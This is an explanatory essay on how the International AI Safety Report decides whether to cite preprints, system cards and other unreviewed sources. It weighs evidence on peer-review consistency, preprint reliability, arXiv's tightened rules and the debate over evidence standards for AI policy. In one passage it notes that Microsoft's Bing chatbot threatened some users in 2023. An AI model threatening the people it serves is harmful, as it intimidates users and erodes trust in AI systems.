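# How the International AI Safety Report Decides Which Preprints and Unreviewed Sources to Cite

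## The Report and the kinds of sources it draws on

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a government-backed synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage them. The project goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) web page, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it.

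The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures dated 1 February 2024, gives the Chair the final decision on the Report's scope, who joins the writing group, and the content, including its wording. Each nation present at Bletchley nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the Panel cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

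The same principles forbid policy recommendations. The Report therefore gives ministers only an account of the evidence, so its choice of sources matters more than it would in an ordinary policy paper.

For the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of over 30 people with "full discretion" over the content, guided by more than 100 experts. The Panel, which by then had nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback. Civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also commented on a draft. Some of the firms whose documents the writers cite could therefore comment on the text, but the writers chose which comments to take up.

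The series began with the interim version of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The second version was planned for the end of 2024 but is dated 29 January 2025 on the Australian government's page, *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). The date of the latest edition comes from Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

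| Edition | Published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | Interim version of the first report |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | First full edition |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | Second full edition, with a narrower scope |

Two shorter Key Updates came out between the full editions, the second on 25 November 2025 (Australian government, *Second key update*, 2025).

The 2026 Report has a narrower scope than the 2025 Report, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The writers chose these risks because scientists understand them least, which means they are also the risks with the fewest settled, well-checked papers to cite.

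### Reviewed papers, preprints and grey literature

In peer review, independent specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The 2026 Report cites a peer-reviewed 2024 article in the journal *Nature* when it lists AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structure of biological molecules.

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it. Most AI preprints are posted on arXiv, a free online server whose moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. The first entry in the 2026 Report's reference list is a preprint from 2025 on the open language model Apertus. The list also includes preprints from bioRxiv, a server for biology.

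Grey literature is material published outside journals, conferences and academic publishers, such as institute reports, company documents, blog posts and online datasets. For example, the 2026 Report cites "Governing Through the Cloud", a 2024 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on how providers of computing power might help regulate AI.

A system card is a kind of grey literature in which a developer describes its own model, including the model's tests and safeguards. The list includes OpenAI's "GPT-5 System Card" of 2025 and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The glossary of the 2026 Report defines the closely related "model card" as a document giving useful information about a model, such as its purpose, training data or benchmark results. System cards are awkward sources because the company that sells the model also writes the account of how safe it is. Yet outsiders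 may have little else to go on, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

The practice is less tidy than these definitions. In machine learning, a paper that isn't in a journal may still have been reviewed, though readers from medicine or economics will probably assume it hasn't. The field publishes mainly through conferences. Researchers submit full papers, referees assess them, and the organisers publish the accepted ones as proceedings. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how researchers frame safety and ethics, drew on 69,290 papers that ten such conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. NeurIPS, one of the largest, grew from 1,898 papers to 5,286 over those years. Conference papers also outnumber journal articles in a neighbouring field. *Application of AI to formal methods* (2024), a survey of AI tools for proving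 that software and hardware behave correctly, found 124 conference papers and 37 journal articles over five years.

Conferences can be selective too. The three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design most leading AI models now use, was peer reviewed for NeurIPS, and the 2026 Report cites it as a NeurIPS paper.

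A paper cited in its arXiv version may still have been peer reviewed. Many authors post a paper there while they wait to hear from a conference, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes, and the arXiv copy stays up after the paper is accepted. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) examines 4,392 papers that had an arXiv copy and eventually appeared at a leading computer science conference. The 2026 Report cites the arXiv version of a 2014 paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, which introduced the "attention" mechanism for translation, although ICLR accepted the paper for its 2015 meeting. A count of arXiv references therefore overstates the number of unreviewed papers, and the status of any one of them can change after the count. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that modify themselves, gives this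 warning about its own figures.

### Where AI safety research appears

AI safety research appears on arXiv, at conferences, in journals, on company websites, in institute reports, and on forums. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and listed what their method would miss. They wrote that preprint servers are often the first outlet for safety research, and that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (a curated forum for research on making AI systems do what people intend) are central places of discussion for certain communities. Kasirzadeh later joined the writing group of the 2026 Report.

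People who track the field search many kinds of sources. The *Methodology* page of a yearly review of technical safety work lists its sources as arXiv, every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post on AI, several collections of links and a number of conference pages. For company research, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used keyword searches of arXiv titles and the companies' own websites. Readers soon wrote in with papers that both of these had missed.

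Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety research appears in each type of venue. The few partial counts that exist disagree, and no field-wide count supports the common claim that most of this research never reaches a journal, though it may be true.

The closest thing to a count by outlet is now four years old. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, 707 arXiv papers and 372 full-length manuscripts from elsewhere. The forum posts outnumber the arXiv papers three to one, but a forum post may be only a page long, and the researchers were collecting text to analyse, not drawing a sample. They also noticed a suspicious drop in their arXiv papers after 2019 and guessed that they had missed some. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment research, ran it over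 arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and added 4,621 papers. With these included, arXiv papers outnumber forum posts by more than two to one. The ratio therefore depends mostly on how thoroughly they searched, and because the classifier was far from perfect, the second ratio deserves little more trust than the first. Their figures also do not separate the arXiv papers that had passed peer review from those that had not.

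They found that theoretical work, including work on governance, tended to appear on the forum, and applied work on arXiv. The outlet therefore depends on the topic, and narrower samples support this. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) collected 50 papers on open agentic systems (AI that acts on a user's behalf, built from openly available parts): 37 were preprints, 10 were peer-reviewed and 3 were publications from laboratories or project pages. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examined 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments, long used in engineering, that a system is safe enough to use. Of these, 40 were journal articles, 31 were conference papers and 35 were arXiv preprints. About a fifth of the papers on agentic systems had therefore been reviewed, compared with well over half of the safety case studies. Both samples are small, and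 neither represents the field as a whole.

More recent counts cover either conferences or arXiv. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 up to the summer of 2026. It labelled 2,328 as safety papers, including 9 from 2019 and 744 from 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety*, also on LessWrong, used one combined search of arXiv and found 351 safety papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. The two counts can't be used to calculate the share of safety papers that pass review, because they define safety differently, a paper may go up on arXiv a year before a conference accepts it, and there are many more reviewed outlets than these three conferences.

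Counts of AI safety research depend heavily on how it is defined. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety-related articles between 2017 and 2022, including work on topics such as algorithmic fairness and data poisoning. Riedel and Deibel counted only work on the safety of "transformative" AI, in traditional formats and from organisations with a safety focus, and found about 360 items for 2016 to 2020.

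The conference count is more useful when broken down by subject. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability (the study of how models work internally), 26 about policy and governance, 9 about AI control (methods for containing a model that may be working against its operators), and 3 about biological risk. The classifier gave each paper only one subject, so some work on biological risk is probably counted under a broader heading such as dangerous-capability tests, and biosecurity specialists have their own journals. Still, the 2026 Report has a section on biological and chemical risks, another on loss of control, and a chapter on risk management. Its writers could not have found enough material for these in the proceedings of the three conferences where most peer review in machine learning takes place.

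### Current evidence and slow review

The Report exists because governments wanted to know the current state of AI safety. Its writers describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in the wrong rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Peer review adds to the wait because it usually takes months and can take much longer. Riedel and Deibel mention "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares that was publicly available by 2017 but didn't appear in a journal until 2020.

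A three-year delay may do little harm to an argument in decision theory, but a test of an AI model becomes outdated sooner. According to the 2026 Report, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A careful study of the earlier systems, submitted to a journal that January, might well have appeared after developers had replaced them. Review is still slow, but the founders of *An Alignment Journal* plan to speed it up by paying reviewers and automating parts of the work, because they think existing outlets serve the field poorly.

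A table near the front of the 2026 Report gives examples of general-purpose AI. They include twelve language systems, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, each with a reference. Eight of the references are to arXiv papers and four are to system cards or model cards. None is to a journal or conference proceedings. If the writers had limited themselves to sources they could cite to a reviewed outlet, they would have had no reference for any of these language systems. The principles of February 2024 had already accepted that not every source would be peer-reviewed.

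## Whether to admit work that has not been peer-reviewed

After accepting that some sources would be unreviewed, the writers still had to decide how many to admit and on what terms. They could have excluded such sources wherever possible, admitted them as freely as journal articles, or admitted each one only after checking it themselves.

Excluding unreviewed work is the easiest policy to explain to a minister, because a specialist outside the writing team will have read every source. It is justified only if review reliably separates sound papers from unsound ones. Admitting preprints freely gives the most current picture, but it relies on most of them being right. Checking sources one by one takes time, and it makes most sense if peer review is useful but insufficient evidence that a paper is sound. Researchers have measured much of what this choice depends on.

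### What peer review filters in machine learning

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS tested how far a paper's fate depends on who reviews it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how they chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two committees, and had both committees judge each of these papers separately. The authors answered both sets of reviews. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the test at the 2021 conference with about five times as many papers, without telling the reviewers that any paper had a second copy.

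| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | about 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Peer review did only somewhat better than random selection, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 disagreement rate is also slightly too low, because it counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6 per cent.

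Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the 203 disputed papers what had happened, and got answers about only 99 of them. In 48 per cent of the answers, the reviewer thought the paper could have gone either way. Another 45 per cent stood by their own committee's decision, and 7 per cent thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely similar earlier work that the other had missed. These cases matter most for the Report, since a reader who sees "NeurIPS" beside a reference will probably assume that somebody checked the proofs, but they seem to be uncommon. At least one committee accepted 302 of the 882 papers, and the chairs eventually rejected four of those for what they considered a fatal flaw.

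Citing only papers that received top honours would not help. Of the papers that both committees reviewed in 2021, one committee picked 29 for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to personal opinion. They modelled the score *y* that reviewer *j* gave to paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and *e* is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. When they fitted the model to about 6,000 scores, the variances of the three terms came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they had removed general harshness, therefore, half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. The model predicts a correlation of about 0.50 between the two committees' average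 scores, and the correlation they observed was 0.55.

They also checked how many citations the papers had seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant relation to citations. Among the rejected papers, 680 of which they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores received more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This evidence is indirect, because citations measure attention more than truth. It is still fairly encouraging for the writers of an evidence synthesis, who need to avoid bad papers more than they need to find brilliant ones.

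Neither experiment measured whether the accepted papers were correct. Two committees can agree and both be wrong, as Cortes and Lawrence point out. Conference reviewers also judge novelty and importance, so NeurIPS may reject a dull but careful replication that the Report needs. The 2014 sample was small, so the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could be anywhere from 38 to 64 per cent. In 2021 some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who already liked their paper, which may have exaggerated the disagreement between committees. Both experiments took place before AI-written submissions became common.

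On this evidence, acceptance at a leading conference is a fair sign that a paper is not among the worst. Not being accepted is a weak sign against a paper, especially one that was never submitted.

### What happens to preprints

The case for admitting preprints freely depends on what they are like as a group. In *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) traced about 77 per cent of 141,961 computer science papers that first appeared on arXiv between 2008 and 2017 to a journal, a conference or another formal outlet. arXiv's own records listed a published version for 28.7 per cent. Searching two bibliographic databases for the same title and first author added 37.0 per cent, and a language model trained to recognise papers under changed titles added another 11 per cent.

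The 77 per cent figure overstates the chance that an unreviewed manuscript would later pass review, because Lin and colleagues counted everything on arXiv as a preprint, including papers that authors posted after a journal or conference had accepted them. They do not say how large the overstatement is, and their sample ends in 2017. They also found that published papers tended to have several authors, more thorough revisions, longer reference lists and available source code. A reader can check these features before peer review, but they predict publication and may be weak evidence that a paper's findings are true.

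A preprint's findings may change even if it passes peer review. The best evidence on this comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors needed results before journals could print them. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 trial preprints from 2021, of which 119 later appeared in peer-reviewed journals. In 65 of the 119, the outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed between the two versions, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

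*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* is less reassuring. It covers 139 studies that had more than one version, not all of them randomised trials. The results changed in 42 of them (30 per cent) and the conclusion in the abstract changed in 33 (24 per cent). The change in results was important in 29 studies, meaning that the estimated effect moved by at least a tenth or the result gained or lost statistical significance. Part of the gap between 2 per cent and 24 per cent must come from differences in the kinds of study and in what each team counted as a changed conclusion. Many of the changes also had nothing to do with a journal, because authors made them between preprint versions. Of the 139 studies, 91 had several preprint versions and only 66 had both a preprint and an article.

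The medical journals *BMJ*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* all let authors cite preprints in their reference lists, according to *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*.

Only part of this applies to AI. The team behind a clinical trial normally fixes its main outcome in advance and reports it in a standard form, which leaves little room for the conclusion to change. People who test AI models have no such standard procedure, and they can change a result a good deal by changing the prompts or the tools they give the model. The medical comparisons also exclude manuscripts that never reached a journal, such as the other 33 trials. AI safety has many more documents like that, since nobody sends system cards or blog posts to referees. The COVID-19 studies support only the claim that the main finding usually survives when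 a competent team posts a paper it means to publish, which doesn't justify treating everything online as equally good.

### What exclusion would cost

A rule against citing unreviewed work can make writers wait a year for a paper that is already public. The preprint on Apertus, an open language model, is the first entry in the 2026 Report's reference list and was posted in September 2025. Suppose it had been submitted to NeurIPS, which in 2021 took submissions until 28 May and announced its decisions on 28 September. On the same timetable, the paper would have been submitted in May 2026 and received a decision in late September, almost eight months after the Report came out. A conference with an autumn deadline would have been quicker, but four months of review starting in September would still have ended in January, leaving very little time to add the paper to a report due on 3 February.

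Citing a paper about one open model a year late does little harm, but a rule admitting only peer-reviewed work would have caused worse losses. Among the main developments since the 2025 Report, Bengio and colleagues list that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also list growing evidence of real cyberattacks that used AI, and name the companies' own security analyses as a source for it. Most company tests and threat reports like these will never be peer-reviewed, so the rule would permanently exclude their findings unless outside researchers managed to repeat the work.

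### The growing stream of weak preprints

The case against freely admitting unreviewed work has become stronger since the project began, because there are now more careless papers whose errors can spread through citations. A survey might cite a flawed preprint, the Report might cite the survey, and an official might cite the Report, by which time the preprint's authors may have withdrawn it.

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. In the last two of those years, submissions to its artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold, according to Avasthi (2026). Growth alone does not show that quality has fallen, since AI tools also help good researchers to work faster. Some of the new papers are plainly bad, however. The Next Web reports a study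 of fabricated citations, in which about one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023. By the first seven weeks of 2026 the rate was one in 277. Most papers in that study were therefore free of the problem, but the rate had risen about tenfold in three years.

arXiv has responded by tightening its rules four times in a year.

| Date | Change at arXiv |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review first |
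| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing arXiv author |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
| 1 October 2026 | Each author may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration |

The October 2025 change is the most directly relevant to the Report. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review articles summarise other people's research, and position papers argue for an opinion. 404 Media reported that arXiv was by then receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little better than lists of references. arXiv described the change as firmer enforcement of an old rule, under which it officially accepted these papers only at its moderators' discretion.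 Authors can still post papers with new research results without peer review.

Much writing on AI governance consists of surveys and position papers, so the Report's writers will find fewer unreviewed ones on arXiv and will get the reviewed ones later. Authors who don't want to wait for review can still post a position paper on their own website without moderation.

The May 2026 ban applies when a paper contains clear proof that its authors did not check a language model's output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model. Some banned authors must then present peer-reviewed work to arXiv, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers, arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting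 AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

The October 2026 limit is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council and is also a senior adviser to the 2026 Report, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. Avasthi objects that the limit ties the amount of published science to the hours that volunteer moderators can spare. Careful authors who work fast do now have to wait. The limit has not yet reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month under the limit. But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1 per cent.

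SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further and turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

Lin and colleagues' figure of 77 per cent therefore describes arXiv as it used to be. A computer science paper posted there in 2017 had probably taken weeks of work, whereas one posted in 2026 may have taken an afternoon. Journals have problems too. 404 Media mentions a serious scientific journal that had to retract a paper with an absurd AI-generated picture of a rat, and referees who cut corners by using ChatGPT. Citing only reviewed papers would give the Report's writers some protection, but less than it would have ten years ago.

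### Whether strict evidence standards delay regulation

The choice of sources is also part of a wider dispute about when governments should act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that demand strong evidence before they regulate AI will act late and make the evidence harder to get.

Casper and colleagues argue that researchers do not study all risks equally. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, so researchers have better evidence of a model's openly hateful statements than of its subtler biases. A record of past success can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it. A government that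 looks only at existing evidence will therefore neglect risks that are hard to study or have no precedent. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

If this is right, requiring peer review would make the problem worse. Review would add to the delay already caused by the researchers, and the Report's coverage would shift towards subjects that conferences tend to accept, such as interpretability, and away from biological risk.

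The historical part of the argument is weaker than the rest because its examples, tobacco and fossil fuels, are ones where the early warnings proved right. A fair test would also count false alarms and rules that governments later regretted, but Casper and colleagues do not attempt one.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors make the best case for the other side, in an article that Casper and colleagues quote and criticise. They ask for a "high evidentiary standard" only where governments pursue highly committal policies. This condition is sensible because a law based on one unreviewed test may well stay in force even if the test turns out to be wrong.

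Casper and colleagues partly agree. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone rules on *what* developers may do with their systems, but not rules on *how* developers work, such as duties to register a model, document its risks or report serious incidents. They argue that these duties impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. The remaining dispute is mostly about how small that burden is. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome things on their list. That is a good reply for those three companies, but it is less convincing for a small developer.

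They also complain that five of the 17 authors had ties to industry that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the argument wrong. The article is itself a small example of slow publication. It was online by October 2024, and a version came out in *Science* in 2025, according to the reference list of *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Casper and colleagues had answered it in February 2025, which they could do only because they were willing to cite an article on a website.

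People from both sides work on the Report. Casper and Bommasani are both in the writing group of the 2026 Report, and three of Bommasani's co-authors (Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Gaël Varoquaux) are senior advisers.

Their dispute is about when to act, and the Report recommends no action, which weakens the case for admitting only peer-reviewed work. Governments can ask for strong evidence before they pass a costly law and still want to know about a worrying preprint, and nobody can judge whether evidence is strong without seeing it. Bommasani's concern does count against admitting unreviewed work freely, since a minister may take any finding in a government-backed report as settled. So does selective disclosure, because if companies publish what suits them, writers who cite company documents without question will repeat the companies' choices.

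Admitting unreviewed work on conditions fits this evidence best, but it makes the writers do the referees' work. There is no obvious reason to expect them to be more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, and each of them must get through many more papers than a conference reviewer does. Outside experts help by reading the drafts, but they comment on the Report's text and may never read the papers it cites. Cortes and Lawrence thought that conference reviewers would do better with clearer criteria for each aspect of a paper. The Report's writers also need written criteria, perhaps more than conference reviewers do, because most of them will be judging papers outside their own speciality.

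## The written rule and how to test a source against it

The Report has had written criteria for its sources since the first edition. The criteria take up less than half a page and leave nearly all the judgement to the people who apply them. They developed from a few sentences that the UK government published in February 2024, about three months before the Interim Report.

### What the 2024 principles require

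The UK government's principles deal with sources in three short paragraphs. Paragraph 7 requires openness about the sources used and contributors' interests. Paragraph 9 accepts that some sources will not be peer-reviewed because the field moves fast, but tells the writers to be "rigorous in citing only high-quality sources". They should also acknowledge the limitations of the evidence they cite, "where relevant", under paragraph 10.

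Paragraph 9 matters most. It does not define "high-quality", but it allows unreviewed work to qualify, so the term cannot just mean peer-reviewed. The government had already chosen to let current information in, so it needed a test of quality other than peer review, and in February 2024 it had none. That summer, after a meeting of experts on AI and international relations, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported the same conflict between rigour and current information.

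Paragraph 10 makes the rule more lenient than it first looks. If a company publishes a useful test of its own model but leaves out the test's weaknesses, the Report's writers can still cite the document as long as they add the missing caveat themselves. Bengio and colleagues do some of this in general terms in the introduction to the 2026 Report, where they write that the evidence on some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, is now robust, while the evidence on others comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

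The principles also call for comprehensive coverage of the risks in scope (paragraph 4), which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 9 when the only source on a risk is poor. The Interim Report partly addressed this by pointing out gaps in the literature, in the hope that somebody would fill them. The 2026 Report also lists evidence gaps in each section. A writer with one weak source can therefore leave it out and report a gap, or cite it with a warning, but the principles give no guidance on when to do which.

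Compliance with paragraph 7 is the easiest to check. Every edition has a numbered reference list and a list of contributors with their affiliations. Some entries add more detail, such as the 2025 Report's note that Pascale Fung, a senior adviser, contributed before taking up a role at Meta. But the contributor lists do not show who funds someone's research or which shares they own. Paragraph 7 also covers only the interests of people who work on the Report. The Report handles the interests of the people who wrote the cited papers separately, with its industry asterisk.

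### The six indicators

The Interim Report was the first text to explain what "high-quality" meant. Its introduction gives six criteria. In plain words, a good source

- adds something new that moves the field forward;
- shows a thorough knowledge of earlier research, credits it and describes it accurately;
- discusses possible objections to its claims fairly;
- explains its methods clearly and examines whether they were a good choice;
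- is open about the weaknesses of those methods;
- has influenced other scientists.

The 2025 Report lists the same six, almost word for word, but calls them "indicators". The change is small but sensible, because people usually expect a source to meet a criterion, whereas a good source may lack an indicator. Bengio's foreword to the 2025 Report lists several changes since the Interim Report but not this one, so it may have been only an editor's preference. Both editions say that the signs of quality "include" these six, so the list was never complete, and the writers were free to use other signs without naming them.

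The introduction to the 2026 Report no longer includes the list, or the sentence that warned readers that some sources were unreviewed and promised to cite only high-quality ones. It keeps only a date limit for new evidence and an admission that the evidence is uneven. The "About this Report" page describes how others reviewed the drafts, but not how the writers chose their sources. The note at the head of the reference list explains only the industry asterisk.

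The writers may have cut the list to save space, and they may well have kept using it. The loss still matters because someone who reads only the 2026 Report cannot learn from its introduction what standard a source had to meet, and this is the edition that concentrates on the risks scientists understand least.

### Whether the principles were revised

Under paragraph 14, the principles should be reviewed and updated before further reports come out. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report were two versions of the first report. According to the UK government's page for the 2025 Report, the writers followed the principles as agreed by the Chair and the Panel. The review was therefore due before the 2026 Report.

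There is little sign that the principles have been reviewed. As of October 2025, the UK government's update log for them listed only one change since publication, a new list of Panel members on 4 July 2025. The 2026 Report came out four months after October, so a revision may have followed. A review could also have ended with a decision to change nothing, which the log would not show. A newer text might also appear on the Report's own website, which now exists for updates and future editions.

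Parts of the old text needed revising. It makes no provision for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, even though the OECD already had a representative on the Panel for the 2025 Report.

Paragraph 15 limits everything after it, including the paragraph that gives the Chair the final decision on content, to the first two versions of the first report. The principles about sources come earlier and have no end date. On paper, then, the 2026 Report still had to cite only high-quality sources, but the provision on who settles a dispute about a source had expired. This probably made no difference in practice, because the 2026 Report's disclaimer still gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for the report.

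### What the public record leaves out

Anyone can see which sources the writers cited, but there appears to be no public record of how they searched for evidence, who screened the sources, whether a second person checked those decisions, or which documents they rejected and why. The principles give the Secretariat administrative work, but they don't make anyone in particular responsible for screening sources.

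The 2026 Report's acknowledgements thank José Luis León Medina for help with "quality control and formatting of citations". That could mean judging whether sources were good enough, but it could equally mean checking that names, dates and links were correct.

The missing list of rejected sources is the most serious of these gaps, because the published references don't show whether the writers turned away half of the documents they considered or almost none. If they turned away almost none, the six indicators did little filtering and were closer to a description of what the writers hoped their sources were like.

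The writers can fairly reply that they have complied with paragraph 7, since it covers only "the sources used". But under paragraph 3, the process of producing the reports should also be open and publicly known, apart from what governments must keep confidential, and the reasons for rejecting a preprint seem unlikely to be confidential. Lack of time is a better excuse. The writers must consider far more documents than they cite, and recording a reason for each rejection would slow a team that already has to work quickly. A short account of the method, with a few examples of rejected sources, would take much less time and give readers most of the information they need.

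### Problems with the indicators

None of the six indicators is compulsory, and the writers give no pass mark or weights. The list therefore doesn't help a writer choose between a new paper with excellent methods and a frank account of its limitations but no influence yet, and an older one that is famous and original but has no discussion of its weaknesses.

If a writer marks each of the six indicators as present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible results for a source, and 2,016 ways to pair two different results. One source is clearly better than the other only if it has every indicator the other has and at least one more. For each indicator, then, either both sources have it, neither has it, or only the better source has it, which makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The two sources are equal in 64 of these, which leaves 665 pairs with a clear winner, about a third of the total. In the other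 two thirds, each source has an indicator that the other lacks, and the writer needs weights to compare them. Real sources are not spread evenly over the 64 results, because authors who describe their methods well also tend to admit their limitations, so the true share of unclear cases is probably lower, though still unlikely to be small.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted software development, uses a stricter system than the International AI Safety Report. It sorts its sources into four tiers, following a scheme from Garousi and colleagues (2019).

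| Tier | Sources | How the paper uses them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer-reviewed journal and conference papers | Primary evidence |
| 2 | arXiv preprints that fully disclose their methods | Provisional evidence, with a warning about peer review |
| 3 | Industry reports based on systematic data | Supplementary evidence, with a note on conflicts of interest where needed |
| 4 | Blog posts, practitioners' analyses and vendors' documentation | Evidence of what practitioners say, not established findings |

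The paper also states a source's tier wherever this materially affects the strength of a claim. A reader can check such a system in minutes, because the tier depends mostly on where the source appeared. This reliance on the outlet is also the system's main weakness. Peer review at a conference is only a rough filter, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, and a careful analysis on an institute's website goes into the same bottom tier as an advertisement. By contrast, none of the Report's indicators mentions the outlet, so a blog post can pass and an article in *Nature* can fail. This is fairer to good unreviewed work but much harder to apply, because somebody has to read the source properly.

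Any attentive reader can check some of the indicators, such as whether a paper has sections on its methods and limitations, but only a specialist can tell whether it describes earlier research accurately or adds anything new. The indicators that a non-specialist can check are also the easiest to imitate. An AI tool can add a polite discussion of objections and a paragraph on limitations to any manuscript in seconds. This is a bigger worry now than in May 2024, when the list first appeared, because arXiv is struggling with careless AI-written submissions.

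Read strictly, the originality indicator would exclude surveys, which summarise other people's research. The 2026 Report cites many of them. Of its first 148 references, 11 have the word "survey" in the title, and six of those are arXiv preprints. It also cites the 2025 Report as the source of a neural network diagram. The 2025 Report is itself a synthesis of existing research, so a strict reading would exclude it too. The writers presumably read the indicator more generously and count a survey as original if it organises a confused field. That seems right, since a good survey often supports a general statement better than any single experiment does. Replications are harder to count as original, even on a generous reading. A team that repeats a famous experiment and gets the same result has added nothing new in the ordinary sense, but has given a government a much better reason to trust the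 finding.

Judging sources by their influence puts new work at a disadvantage. The 2026 Report covers evidence published before December 2025, so a preprint from September 2025, such as the one on Apertus, had under three months to influence anybody. A 2015 *Nature* article on deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, also in the reference list, had had ten years. If the writers gave influence much weight, they would tend to choose older papers, which in this field describe systems that people no longer use.

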